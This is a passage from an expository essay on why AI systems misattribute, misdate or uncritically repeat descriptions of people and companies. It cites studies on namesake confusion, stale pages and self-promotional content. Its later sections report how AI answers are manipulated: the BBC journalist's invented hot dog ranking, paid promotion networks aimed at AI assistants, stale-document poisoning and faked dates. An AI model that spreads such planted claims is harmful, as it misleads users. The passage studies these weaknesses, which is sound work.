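Lee and colleagues built the most direct test. They took names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different entities that share a name, and generated 36,098 questions that have a different answer for each entity. In the main experiment, five models answered questions using up to five documents about different entities that shared a name. A complete answer gave every entity's full name with the right fact. The worst kind of answer was a merged answer, which combined facts about different entities.

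One question was "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 gave both names with their dates. Llama2-7b, a small open model, wrote that Senator Grundy had served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Both sets of dates came from accurate documents, but the answer combined two men into one.

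GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% when the prompt included two worked examples. Lee and colleagues also scored how well each answer paired the facts with the right full names. Without the examples, no model reached 0.5 out of 1, although all of them scored between 0.70 and 0.80 when they received a document about only one entity. Some of this gap comes from omissions, because an answer also loses marks if it covers one senator correctly and ignores the other. The examples raised GPT-4's score from 0.47 to 0.65. These are old models, and the gain from two examples suggests that much of the problem came from not asking them to separate namesakes. But the test was easier in one way, because every entity in it had a Wikipedia article.

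The fact-checking method from the previous section, which splits text into single claims, can make merged answers harder to catch. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" in which sources on an American football figure support some claims and sources on a swimmer support the rest. A checker that takes the claims one at a time finds support for all of them, and would miss the problem unless it also checked whether the sources were about the same man.

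More recently, Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, loaded 167,050 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and asked a language model 20 questions about them, three times each, under three system designs. The hardest questions involved a person who shared a surname with at least one other person in the filings. When the model wrote its own database queries, it confidently gave false answers in 6 of 60 attempts, each time confusing people with the same surname. When the system first matched the person to an SEC identification number, it gave no such answers. Ordinary text search also gave none, but it answered only 3 of the 20 questions correctly on all three attempts, compared with 16 for the design that used identification numbers. Amin chose the names so that matching by surname would fail, so the 6 in 60 rate is weak evidence of how common the error is in normal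 use.

Sometimes a search finds two candidates but shows the model only one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested AI agents on customer records at a simulated shop where a lookup matched two customers. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first and either hid the other or included them only in a count of matches, many agents changed the wrong account. Showing the agents every match reduced the errors.

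Banks have a strong interest in matching descriptions to the right person, because they search for bad press about their customers. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system for this task. It searches for a name and reads the top ten results. A language model assesses whether each page describes "a person named [NAME]", how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. The model then gives an overall risk score from 0 to 1. Average scores were 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions, depending on the model, and 0.015 to 0.029 for people chosen as unlikely to have any bad press.

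The identity question asks about the name rather than the person, so the separation, though it looks excellent, doesn't show that the system can tell namesakes apart. If a bank searched by name alone for an innocent namesake of a sanctioned person, it would get the same ten pages and presumably much the same score. The test could hardly have revealed this, because the "clean" names belonged to prolific computer scientists, whose own work probably fills their search results. People on regulators' watchlists averaged only about 0.17. Chernakov and colleagues take this as a sign of milder risk, but an obscure person whose results are mostly about namesakes would score low too. The system can accept a date of birth or an employer along with the name, and whether a bank supplies them may matter more than which model it uses.

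Systems matched information to the wrong people before language models existed. Pham and colleagues note that major credit agencies marked people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of people under government sanctions.

### Whether identifiers, photographs, places and dates would settle most cases

Names are a bad way to identify people, so programs should check other details too, and one may not be enough. As an invented example, suppose that 20 people share a name and a page is equally likely to be about any of them. The odds that it is about the right one are 1 to 19. Now suppose the page gives a home town that matches, and that such a match occurs 90% of the time for the right person and 5% of the time for a namesake. That is a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 19, or a probability of about 49%. A matching occupation with the same ratio, if it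 is independent of the town, raises the probability to about 94%.

MacIsaac's case would have been easy to resolve on this basis, because the first name, province and occupation were all available and, by most accounts, each indicated someone else. Amin's result also supports the reply, at least for entities that have an official number.

Many records have no identification number to show which person or organisation they describe. SEC filings give identification numbers for company directors but not for subsidiaries, and Amin could link only 246 of 200,869 subsidiaries (0.12%) to a company with its own filings. Two people who build search tools inside companies, interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), found it hard to tell whether two entries referred to the same entity or just had similar names. One recommended a single identity system for the whole organisation.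 The web has no such system for private individuals.

Programs also ignore identifiers that they have. In *KC-Bench* (2026), AI agents in a simulated shop had to notice when a customer's name and e-mail address didn't match the shop's records. They often carried on anyway, and they noticed blatant mismatches, such as "lee jack" with an address beginning "SimMaria", no more often than subtle ones. *KC-Bench* recommends that ordinary software, not the language model, should enforce identity checks. This is good advice for a shop with a customer database, but it is harder to follow on the open web, where a program has to work out from running text that a page gives a different town.

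Private people may not want a program to collect or repeat the details that best tell them apart, such as a home address or date of birth. In the simulated shop with two matching customers, even a partly masked list of matches revealed the other customer's street name. Photographs avoid some of this privacy problem, and a face would distinguish most people who share a name. But a program often has only nearby text to identify the person in a photograph, which brings back the problem of names that merely appear together.

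Identifiers don't help someone in Bernklau's position. Copilot had his correct name, region and home address, and a photograph would have matched too, so better identification would only have made the false description more convincing. Checking for a sentence that applied the description to him would have helped, because there wasn't one.

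## Whether the description is still true

The fourth premise is that nothing relevant has changed since the description was published. When a company replaces its chief executive, nobody corrects every article that names the old one. Those articles now contain stale descriptions, which were true when published but no longer are. Stale descriptions are hard to spot because the name, the office and the source are all correct for the date of the article.

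### Three dates

Every description has a period when it was true, a date when somebody published it, and a date when a program collected it. Programs often store only one of these.

Suppose the old article that GPT-5.6 Luna cited in the PayPal example was published in 2024. It was collected in August 2026, and its description stopped being true no later than 1 March 2026, when Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss. Of these three dates, only the date when the description stopped being true settles whether it is still true. The article could not have included that date, because nobody in 2024 knew when Chriss would leave.

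PROFILE stored the date when it collected each description. For John Major, the only clue to the publication date was the name of the source file, which covered Reuters stories from March to June 1995. Radev and McKeown considered choosing between descriptions by how recently each had entered the database. This works reasonably well for a program that reads only the day's news. But if the program also searches older pages, a 1995 article it read yesterday will seem more recent than a 1997 article it read last week.

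Publication dates can also mislead, because a site may change a page's "last updated" date after fixing its layout. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) told the people checking their results to separate when a claim was valid from when a document was published, updated or accessed. They added that a newer page does not necessarily describe a newer event.

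### Turning "prime minister" into "former prime minister"

Radev and McKeown planned a rule that would add "former" to a stored "prime minister" once a successor appeared. The edit is easy, because "former" is just one more modifier in the database, but knowing when to make it is much harder.

The program first has to check whether two descriptions refer to the same office. "Italy's prime minister" includes the country, but 58 of the 136 descriptions that PROFILE found for Major were just "prime minister". If the program matched only those two words, a report that Lamberto Dini had succeeded Berlusconi would have led it to label Major a former prime minister too. The program also needs data on how many people can hold the office at once, because a company can appoint a new director without replacing anyone, while a new Italian prime minister replaces the previous one.

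The program also needs at least the publication dates of articles to put events in the right order. Carlo Azeglio Ciampi was prime minister before Berlusconi, but if the program stored Berlusconi's description and then read a 1993 article about Ciampi, it would wrongly record Ciampi as his successor. The rule also does nothing until a successor appears, so a description can stay out of date after a post falls vacant, a company closes or an office-holder dies.

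A modern language model can handle most of these complications if it finds a page that explains the succession. Adding "former" to a description makes it last longer, because it then becomes wrong only if the person returns to office. This is rare, but when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, four years of articles calling him a "former president" went out of date.

### How quickly descriptions go out of date

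The chance that a description is stale depends on its age and on how long people usually hold the office. Suppose an office changes hands at a constant rate, with a mean tenure of five years, or about 1,826 days. The chance of a change on any given day is then 1 in 1,826. For the description to survive a year, there must be no change on any of 365 days:

(1 − 1/1,826)^365 ≈ 0.82.

The chance that the description still holds after t years is e^(−t/5), where e is about 2.718. After five years, the average stay, the chance is 37%. It is below half because a few people stay for a very long time, which raises the average.

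| Mean tenure | Still true after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 61% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 years | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 20 years | 95% | 78% | 61% |

The relevant age is the time since the description was last known to be true, which may be longer than the age of the page. If a page from this year copies a five-year-old biography, the chance that the biography is still true is 37% for a five-year tenure.

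*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) describes a way to estimate automatically how long a fact will stay true. The method adds the word "lasting" and a blank to a statement, and a trained language model fills the blank with one of 13 durations. In two of the question collections the paper covers, most facts change over months to decades. A single expiry date for all web pages would therefore discard many descriptions that are still true and keep many that are outdated.

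A constant rate is a simplification that works badly for offices with fixed terms. An article from December 2024 that called Joe Biden the US president was certain to go out of date within two months, whatever the average tenure. The calculation may also underestimate how often people get an outdated answer, because they probably look up a chief executive more often when the job has just changed hands.

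A search that finds no successor is evidence that the description still holds, and this evidence is stronger for better-known offices. Suppose a search would find a new chief executive 90% of the time if there were one, and would never wrongly report one. Finding nothing is then ten times as likely if the old chief executive is still there, a likelihood ratio of 10. With a mean tenure of five years, this raises the probability that a one-year-old description is still true from 82% to 98%, and that a five-year-old description is still true from 37% to 85%. But a small charity's change of treasurer may never be reported online, so finding nothing has a ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

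### How much searching helps

The 225 changed facts in the study by Walters and colleagues covered 47 athletes' moves to new clubs, 43 deaths and 13 changes of senior officers at large companies, along with quarterly revenues, drug labels and chemical classifications. Each fact had an old value and a current one, so the researchers could tell outdated answers from other mistakes.

When seven model configurations received identical search results, their accuracy at checking claims rose by 27 to 42 percentage points. On open questions, such as which club a footballer plays for, they gave the current answer 86 to 95% of the time. Without the web, Luna did so only 23% of the time.

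Hu and colleagues found smaller but substantial gains on 144 much harder questions. With web search, GPT-5.4's score rose from 49% to 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34% to 65%. All 13 models in the main comparison improved, though Gemma 4 gained only two points. But when two outside search tools replaced OpenAI's own, GPT-5.4 scored 41% and 36%, both below its score without search.

Mistakes that remain after a search often occur because old and new information appear side by side. For the athletes in Walters and colleagues' study, the snippets included the current club 72% of the time and the old club 70% of the time. When the six configurations using open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered questions about these athletes from snippets alone, 20% of their answers were out of date, compared with 2% when they cited a page they had opened.

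That comparison doesn't prove opening the page caused the improvement. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, also opened pages least often, so the answers from snippets came disproportionately from a model that would have made more mistakes anyway. Walters and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, where they asked three models to check claims that named an athlete's former club. The prompt included either a list of search results or the athlete's current Wikipedia page.

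| Model | Accepted the old club, with search results | Accepted the old club, with the page supplied |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

gemma-4-31b had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. Supplying the page may have helped partly because the models no longer had to pick the right one. To investigate why qwen3-8b still failed when given the page, the researchers estimated which club it favoured at successive stages of its computation. In the failures, it favoured the new club at first but switched to the old one near the end. The model had apparently used the page, but not enough to change its answer.

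In another test, closer to how descriptions appear in real text, the models received short fact sheets with one outdated line. The sheet on the footballer Bernardo Silva, for example, correctly described his wedding and his French bulldog but still listed him at Manchester City after his move to Real Madrid. When the models were asked to judge a sheet's accuracy, GLM-5.3-Flash missed the outdated line 2% of the time, Luna 5% and qwen3-8b 33%. Failures were usually more common when the models were asked only to add sources. Luna supplied sources without pointing out the outdated line for 12% of the sheets, and gpt-oss-120b did so for 66%. A user who asks a model to add references to a biography may therefore get back an outdated description with a link attached.

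Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are probably too high for the best current systems. On the other hand, most of the prompts required a fixed answer format that let the model say it couldn't verify the claim. In a test without the web, Luna accepted false claims 17.5 points less often with this format than with ordinary prose.

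### Old and new pages together

An outdated page can cause a model to abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They took questions that a model could already answer correctly and asked them again with one outdated official document in the prompt. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model changed 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the models were instructed to follow the document, these figures rose to 66% and 75%.

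The models in that experiment received no current document that could have corrected the old one. An earlier benchmark, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), tested what happens when both are present. *HoH* compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and generated 96,124 questions from them. On a sample of 10,000, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% correctly when it received one current passage and two irrelevant ones. Adding a single outdated passage reduced this to 81%, and the share of wrong or misleading answers rose from 4% to 15%. The prompt included the current date, the date each document had last changed and an instruction to prefer the most current information. These models are old, but a designer might still expect that instruction to solve the problem.

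Hu and colleagues investigated which stage of a search causes such failures. For each wrong answer, they first checked whether the model had retrieved the pages it needed, or other pages with the same information. If not, they checked whether its queries had been reasonable. They then ran the model again with only the necessary pages. If it still failed, it couldn't interpret them. If it succeeded, they added the other search results and ran it once more. If it then failed, those results had distracted it.

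Most failures came after retrieval. Of the GPT-5.4 failures reviewed, 89% involved a mistake after retrieval and 28% involved a bad query or a missing page. (One answer could fail in both ways.) For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. The main cause was distraction by conflicting pages, which suggests that a better search engine alone would not fix most of these errors. However, 64 of the 144 questions came from a set that experts had revised until leading models failed them. Ordinary questions about who holds an office are easier, and OpenAI and Google have both since released stronger models.

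To find out which pages do the most damage, the researchers built fixed sets of documents, keeping the necessary pages and varying the rest. The results for GPT-5.4-mini were as follows.

| Other pages in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Outdated pages | 65% |
| Outdated pages, and pages that answer a slightly different question | 56% |
| The same, with republished and fabricated pages | 43% |
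| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34% |

A republished page here means an old page with a new date and an unchanged claim. For example, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea shared the record for Album of the Year wins, with four each, until February 2024. The republished page repeats this outdated claim under a 2026 date. Real websites also put new dates on old articles to attract clicks.

Hu and colleagues added republished and fabricated pages together, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The best clue to the effect of the date alone is another test, in which they swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points. This swap is harsher than ordinary republication, because it also gives the correct page an old date, but it shows that the models relied on the date as well as the content.

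### Whether to prefer the newest page

The obvious remedy is to prefer the newest page. This would have worked for PayPal if the search results had included an announcement of Lores's appointment, and it works well when every page concerns the same fact and has the right date. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested it on facts such as people's teams, employers and political positions, taken from Wikidata, a public database. An ordinary similarity search put the current version first for 46% of the questions. Choosing the more recent of the top two results raised this to 93%.

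Part of this success came from facts that had changed only once. For facts with three or more versions, the rule found the current version only 53% of the time, because that version often wasn't among the top two results. A program could look further down the list, but that would require knowing how many versions there were.

Many tests also make the rule of choosing the newest document look better than it is. Hu and colleagues found that in two earlier benchmarks, including HoH, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a program that always followed the rule would get most of those questions right. The rule fails when a newer page is about something else, or about the past. For example, an article marking the thirtieth anniversary of the 1995 Conservative leadership contest might well call Major "the prime minister". It would be newer than a 1998 profile that correctly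 called him "the former prime minister".

Favouring recent pages can also exclude good ones. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine favour recent documents, the share of searches with an outdated page in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a page containing the right answer also fell, from 87% to 70%. A correct description may be on an old page because nobody has needed to write it again.

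Dates are easy to fake as well. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) put invented publication dates on passages and asked seven models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, to rank them by relevance. All seven ranked passages higher when they had recent dates, and some passages moved by up to 95 places. An instruction to prefer new pages may therefore strengthen a bias models already have. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a ranking method that used dates reduced the harm from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

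Showing a model the dates matters more than sorting the results by date. In Murshed's test, the sorted results still contained old versions below the current one. When the models answered from the five best results without seeing any dates, sorting reduced accuracy from 56% to 33% for qwen2.5:14b, a small model, but raised it from 61% to 68% for GLM-4.6, a larger one. Both models got about 95% right when the year was shown beside each statement.

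Ahmed and colleagues also found that changing the current date alone made little difference. Models given the same document answered almost identically whether the date was before or after the guidance had changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Murshed's result, because Murshed's models could compare two dated statements and pick the later one, while Ahmed and colleagues' models had only one document, and its date didn't show whether the advice still applied.

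Stating when the old guidance had stopped applying did work. Qwen2.5 72B then switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or all 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. The equivalent in a description of a person is an end date, such as "chief executive until March 2026", which is more useful than the date of the page.

An old page rarely gives that end date, so a program usually has to find it on a page about the successor. The wording of the query therefore matters. In the PayPal case, Luna searched PayPal's own site for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", which was likely to return pages calling Chriss the chief executive whether or not he still was. A search for "PayPal chief executive" would have had a better chance of finding Lores. None of these studies compared the two kinds of query, but the change would take almost no effort.

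### Overwriting old descriptions or marking them as ended

A program that stores descriptions can overwrite outdated ones, so that Lores replaces Chriss as "chief executive of PayPal" and the earlier record disappears. Or it can invalidate them, keeping the old record but marking it as no longer current.

In Murshed's main test, which used a program that reliably recognised when two statements were about the same fact, overwriting and invalidating both put the current version first 97% of the time. Overwriting needed 467 records and invalidating 995, but the extra records let a program undo a wrong merge. With a cruder matching program, invalidating did slightly worse than overwriting (82% against 86%).

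For descriptions of people, invalidating an outdated entry is usually better than deleting it. A sentence about June 1995 should call John Major "prime minister" or "then prime minister", and a database that holds only his latest description can't support either phrase. Murshed also warns against deletion when the history is needed as a record, such as in audits or disputed claims about a person.

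Both methods depend on knowing which statement came later. A program that overwrites each stored statement with the next one to arrive relies on news arriving in order. When Murshed delivered the old version of a quarter of the facts after the new one, overwriting's score fell from 97% to 73%. When the order was completely random, it fell to 47%, about the same as doing nothing. This is a serious weakness for programs that collect descriptions from the web, because search results arrive in no useful order. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date fixed the problem completely, but that method's score fell to 49% when Murshed scrambled the dates instead.

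Marking a record as ended also doesn't help if the search doesn't use the mark. In a smaller test, Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, correctly marked most of the outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use those marks and put the current fact first 35% of the time. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid facts first, the figure rose to 83%.

A program may encounter an old description again because it has reread an old page, in which case it should leave the description marked as ended, or because the person has returned to office. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests memory systems on both cases, and one of its systems has an optional guard against reviving a value it has already retired. Such a guard would stop a program from listing Berlusconi as the current prime minister after reading a reprinted 1994 article. But if the guard relied only on having seen the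 description before, it would also have rejected correct reports of his return in June 2001, and the program would have kept calling him "former prime minister" for almost five years while he was in office.

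## Descriptions that people and companies write about themselves

The third premise is that the source was right about the person or organisation when it published the description. For most small companies and many people, the easiest sources to find are their own websites, press releases or social media profiles. A self-description is one published by its subject or by someone acting for them. Its author usually knows the facts best, but also has the most to gain from distorting them.

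### When a self-description is evidence

The likelihood ratio helps separate useful self-descriptions from useless ones. Suppose a company's website names Anna Berg as its finance director. If she holds the post, the site might name her 80% of the time. If she doesn't, it might still name her 0.1% of the time, perhaps by mistake. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 0.1%, or 800. A reader who thought the claim 10% likely beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should now think it about 99% likely (odds of 800 to 9).

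Suppose the same website calls the company "the world's leading supplier of industrial valves". If 60% of suppliers that deserve the title publish a phrase like this, and so do 50% of those that don't, the ratio is only 1.2. If one supplier in 20 deserves the title, reading the phrase raises the probability that this company does from 5% to about 6%.

These figures are invented, but the two claims do differ. Naming the wrong finance director would confuse the bank, the auditors and Berg herself, and gain the company nothing. The company might win customers by calling itself "leading", however, and nobody can disprove it.

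The search consultant Lily Ray (2026) reports in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google's AI, when asked for the best project management software, cited self-promoting lists from Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi. At most one of the four can be the best by any single standard.

A statement is much stronger evidence when it hurts the company that makes it. The software company DoorLoop ranked itself seventh in its own list of rental management programs. Few companies would do that unless they believed some competitors were better, at least for some customers.

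People and companies decide some facts about themselves. A company appoints its finance director, and people decide what name they use, what religion they profess and whether they will stand for office. Their own statements are usually the best evidence of these facts, although an old statement can mislead, as PayPal's article about Alex Chriss did.

Other claims are about facts that others can check, such as "founded in 1962", "chartered accountant" or "Olympic medallist". People do lie about these things, so how far such a claim can be trusted depends partly on how likely they think it is that anyone will check. A checker can at least see from the claim which record to consult.

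Then there is praise, such as "leading", "trusted" or "visionary", which neither the subject's own word nor an outsider's check can settle.

### The BBC's hot dog experiment

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get AI systems to repeat his praise of himself. Ray had told him that companies were influencing chatbots just by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain wrote a page on his personal site titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He claimed that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked himself first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. The rest of the list included invented people and real reporters who had let him use their names.

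Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's systems copied Germain's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, but it may just have been slower to find the page.

The answers changed after Germain published his story. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview said none were known for it. After further questions it mentioned a "misinformation case", but did not name Germain or link to his page, and it called his experiment a "recent study". ChatGPT first gave a list of hypothetical champions, with the journalist Kara Swisher at the top. When Gizmodo pressed it for real information, it named Germain, linked to his page and dismissed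 the claim as misleading or a joke.

These corrections may have covered only the famous example. Germain had also written a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, interviewer Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for them during the conversation, and Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic.

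Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the AI system still named him as champion. Germain attributes this to several other pages that had by then repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

The experiment used one page and one obscure question. Gizmodo found almost no search interest in the topic, and no other page competed with Germain's or contradicted it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone could overturn a well-documented fact, such as who runs PayPal, in the same way. The question also implied that some technology journalists were known for eating hot dogs, which encouraged the systems to name one.

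But many people and small companies have no competing pages either. A consultant who claims on a personal website to be "London's top expert in marine insurance fraud" may face as little competition as Germain did.

### How often AI answers rely on self-descriptions

Most figures on this subject come from companies that sell marketing tools and so have an interest in making it seem important. In *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, a study for the search-software company Ahrefs, Allsopp (2025) gave ChatGPT 750 requests to recommend software, products or marketing agencies. Blog posts listing the "best" options made up 43.8% of the pages it cited. That figure includes lists by any publisher, whereas Germain told Scientific American that ChatGPT cited a company's own list ranking itself first in about 44% of cases. In Allsopp's study, ChatGPT cited a recommended company's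 own list for 34% of the software requests, 17% of the agency requests and 4% of the product requests. It cited makers' own product pages for 87% of the product requests.

Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covers 232,000 citations across 13,000 "best of" lists about software, collected between December 2025 and February 2026. About 11% of the citations were to lists that ranked the publisher's own product first. The rate was 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity.

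In *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, Kumar (2026), who works for the tracking company Ranqo, classified 149,912 citations collected while tracking 102 brands. Only 2.9% were to the tracked brand's own site, while 75.2% were to other companies' sites. The true share of citations to self-descriptions is higher than 2.9% by an unknown amount, because that figure excludes cases where a competitor's site is cited for a description of that competitor. For example, an answer about the best running shoes usually describes several makers and may cite each maker's own site.

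By contrast, *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) found that AI search strongly favoured third-party coverage over companies' own pages, much more than Google's ordinary search did. Third-party coverage is often not independent, though, which makes this finding less reassuring. Gizmodo reports that Germain found answers taken straight from press releases on hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts.

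Companies can also pay for articles that look independent. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese marketing agency, then used the accounts that published them to find others. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, which had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or experts. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the median account had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers.

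Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants to recommend products and services of the kinds that these accounts promoted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share rises to 7.2% if apparent copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client is included, though some of those pages were genuine coverage. Pages directly from the network made up 18% of those cited by Baidu's Wenxin and none of those cited by ChatGPT. These shares would presumably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose topics that the network was targeting.

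In a separate set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time. This doesn't prove that the articles got the clients named, because clients with more articles were not named more often and some also had independent coverage.

### Generative engine optimisation and deception

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will use them in answers. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which tries to get pages ranked high in search results. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 study. As Chen and Chen summarise the study, adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. One of the study's measures of visibility was the number of words in the answer that drew on the page,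 with more weight for words near the start.

Those tests mostly measured what a model does with pages it has already received, so they don't show that a search would find the page. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 45 GEO studies that makes a similar criticism. In that survey, the most reproducible ways for a page to gain visibility were being relevant to the question and being well placed in the text the model receives. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most GEO methods had no effect or did harm, while ordinary search engine optimisation still worked.

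Some generative engine optimisation (GEO) makes pages more informative. *What Gets Cited* (2026) advises companies to state prices and specifications, keep dates current and let outsiders test their products, all of which makes their claims easier to check. It also advises replacing hedges with claims backed by evidence, which is fine if the evidence exists. But a company that changes "one of the region's larger suppliers" to "the region's largest supplier" without evidence makes the sentence easier to quote and possibly false.

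GEO becomes deception when a page makes false claims or hides who is behind it. Germain's page was false, but anyone could see that he had written it about himself. An article in the Chinese network could deceive readers even if it was accurate, because they couldn't tell that the company it praised had paid for it. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable as advertising.

Lists in which a company ranks itself first are harder to classify. Allsopp notes that the companies almost always describe themselves in the third person, as if someone else had written the list. A careful reader can still see whose website it is. If an AI system writes that the company "is widely considered the best supplier", its readers lose that clue. The system also breaks the fifth premise by suggesting that many people agree.

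### Whether self-promotion changes AI answers

Ahrefs tested self-promotional content on its own brands. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes 34 pages that promoted either the company's established software or its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve. Ahrefs then tracked 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot between February and May 2026.

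The pages seem to have helped the conference much more than the software. After Ahrefs published them, the conference appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant where it had been absent before. In 82% of these, the answer cited one of the new pages, compared with 6% for the established brand. By May, Copilot mentioned the conference in 65% of its answers to one question, up from almost none before the pages went live, while ChatGPT never mentioned it in answer to the same question. Ahrefs didn't track a similar conference without such pages, so other publicity may explain some of the increase.

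Of the assistants' answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% recommended other events and didn't mention the conference.

Ray found this even more often in Google's AI Overviews, in a test of 100 questions about business software on three dates between April and June 2026. The Overviews cited companies' self-promoting lists 323 times, and in 224 of those (69%) they did not recommend the company that published the list. When asked about survey software, for example, Google cited two lists by Pollfish but recommended four of its competitors.

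This is a sensible way to use such a list. A company would call itself the best whether or not it was, but it has less reason to praise its competitors, so its praise for them is somewhat better evidence. It still has some reason to include famous competitors, because they make the list look more convincing. Ray believes that Google deliberately changed how it treats these lists, but there are no comparable figures from before April, and Google may always have tended to leave out little-known companies.

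### How search and AI companies have responded

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. PPC Land reports that by May 2025 search specialists had already publicly documented AI Overviews citing lists in which companies ranked themselves first.

Google appears to have acted first in its ordinary search results. Ray examined more than 40 sites whose search traffic began to fall around 20 January 2026. Many had published hundreds or thousands of list articles in which they called themselves the best. Most also used other dubious tactics, such as mass-produced AI articles, so the lists may not have been the only cause. Peec AI found no sustained fall in AI citations of such lists up to February, but suggests that changes to ordinary search may take longer to affect AI answers.

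In mid-May 2026 Google changed its rules to clarify that its existing spam policies also covered AI answers, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The opening definition of spam, which Gizmodo reports had not previously mentioned AI, now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google may lower the ranking of sites that do this or remove them from the results.

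Manipulation is harder to define. Google's examples include hidden text, bought links and large numbers of low-value pages, but a company that publishes one honest-looking list with itself at the top doesn't clearly fall under any of these. Google also prohibits placing third-party material on a site mainly to exploit that site's high ranking, but it doesn't normally treat press release services as breaking this rule.

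Some AI systems now include warnings in their answers instead. When Ray asked about the best search experts, Google's AI Overview included a warning that the field was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts", and Claude's answers often included a similar one.

Cracking down on one kind of page may lead marketers to write another. In March 2026 a national television programme in China showed how a generative engine optimisation (GEO) service had made major AI assistants recommend a fictitious product. On the main Bilibili accounts that Tang and colleagues studied, ranked lists fell from 50% of promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while articles with titles such as "Which brand works best?" became more common. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agencies were avoiding detection or their clients had asked for something different.

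A better defence would be for models to recognise weak sources in any format. In *RAGCap-Bench*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick out the less credible sources from a set. The models identified exactly the right ones in 10 to 40% of questions, and GPT-5.5 did so in 35%. These scores understate how well the models would do in normal use, because the researchers removed easy questions and marked an answer wrong if it contained any mistake. With partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 84%.

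### Wikipedia's conditions for self-published sources

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with self-descriptions for years. They generally avoid self-published material, but their policy on verifiability lets them use it for information about its author if it meets five conditions:

1. It is neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim.
2. It makes no claims about third parties.
3. It makes no claims about events that are not directly related to the author.
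4. There is no reasonable doubt that it is authentic.
5. The article as a whole does not rely mainly on such sources.

The first four can be applied to a single description.

| Self-description | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our finance director is Anna Berg" | Accept | It is a routine fact about the company's own staff |
| "The world's leading supplier" | Reject | It is self-serving |
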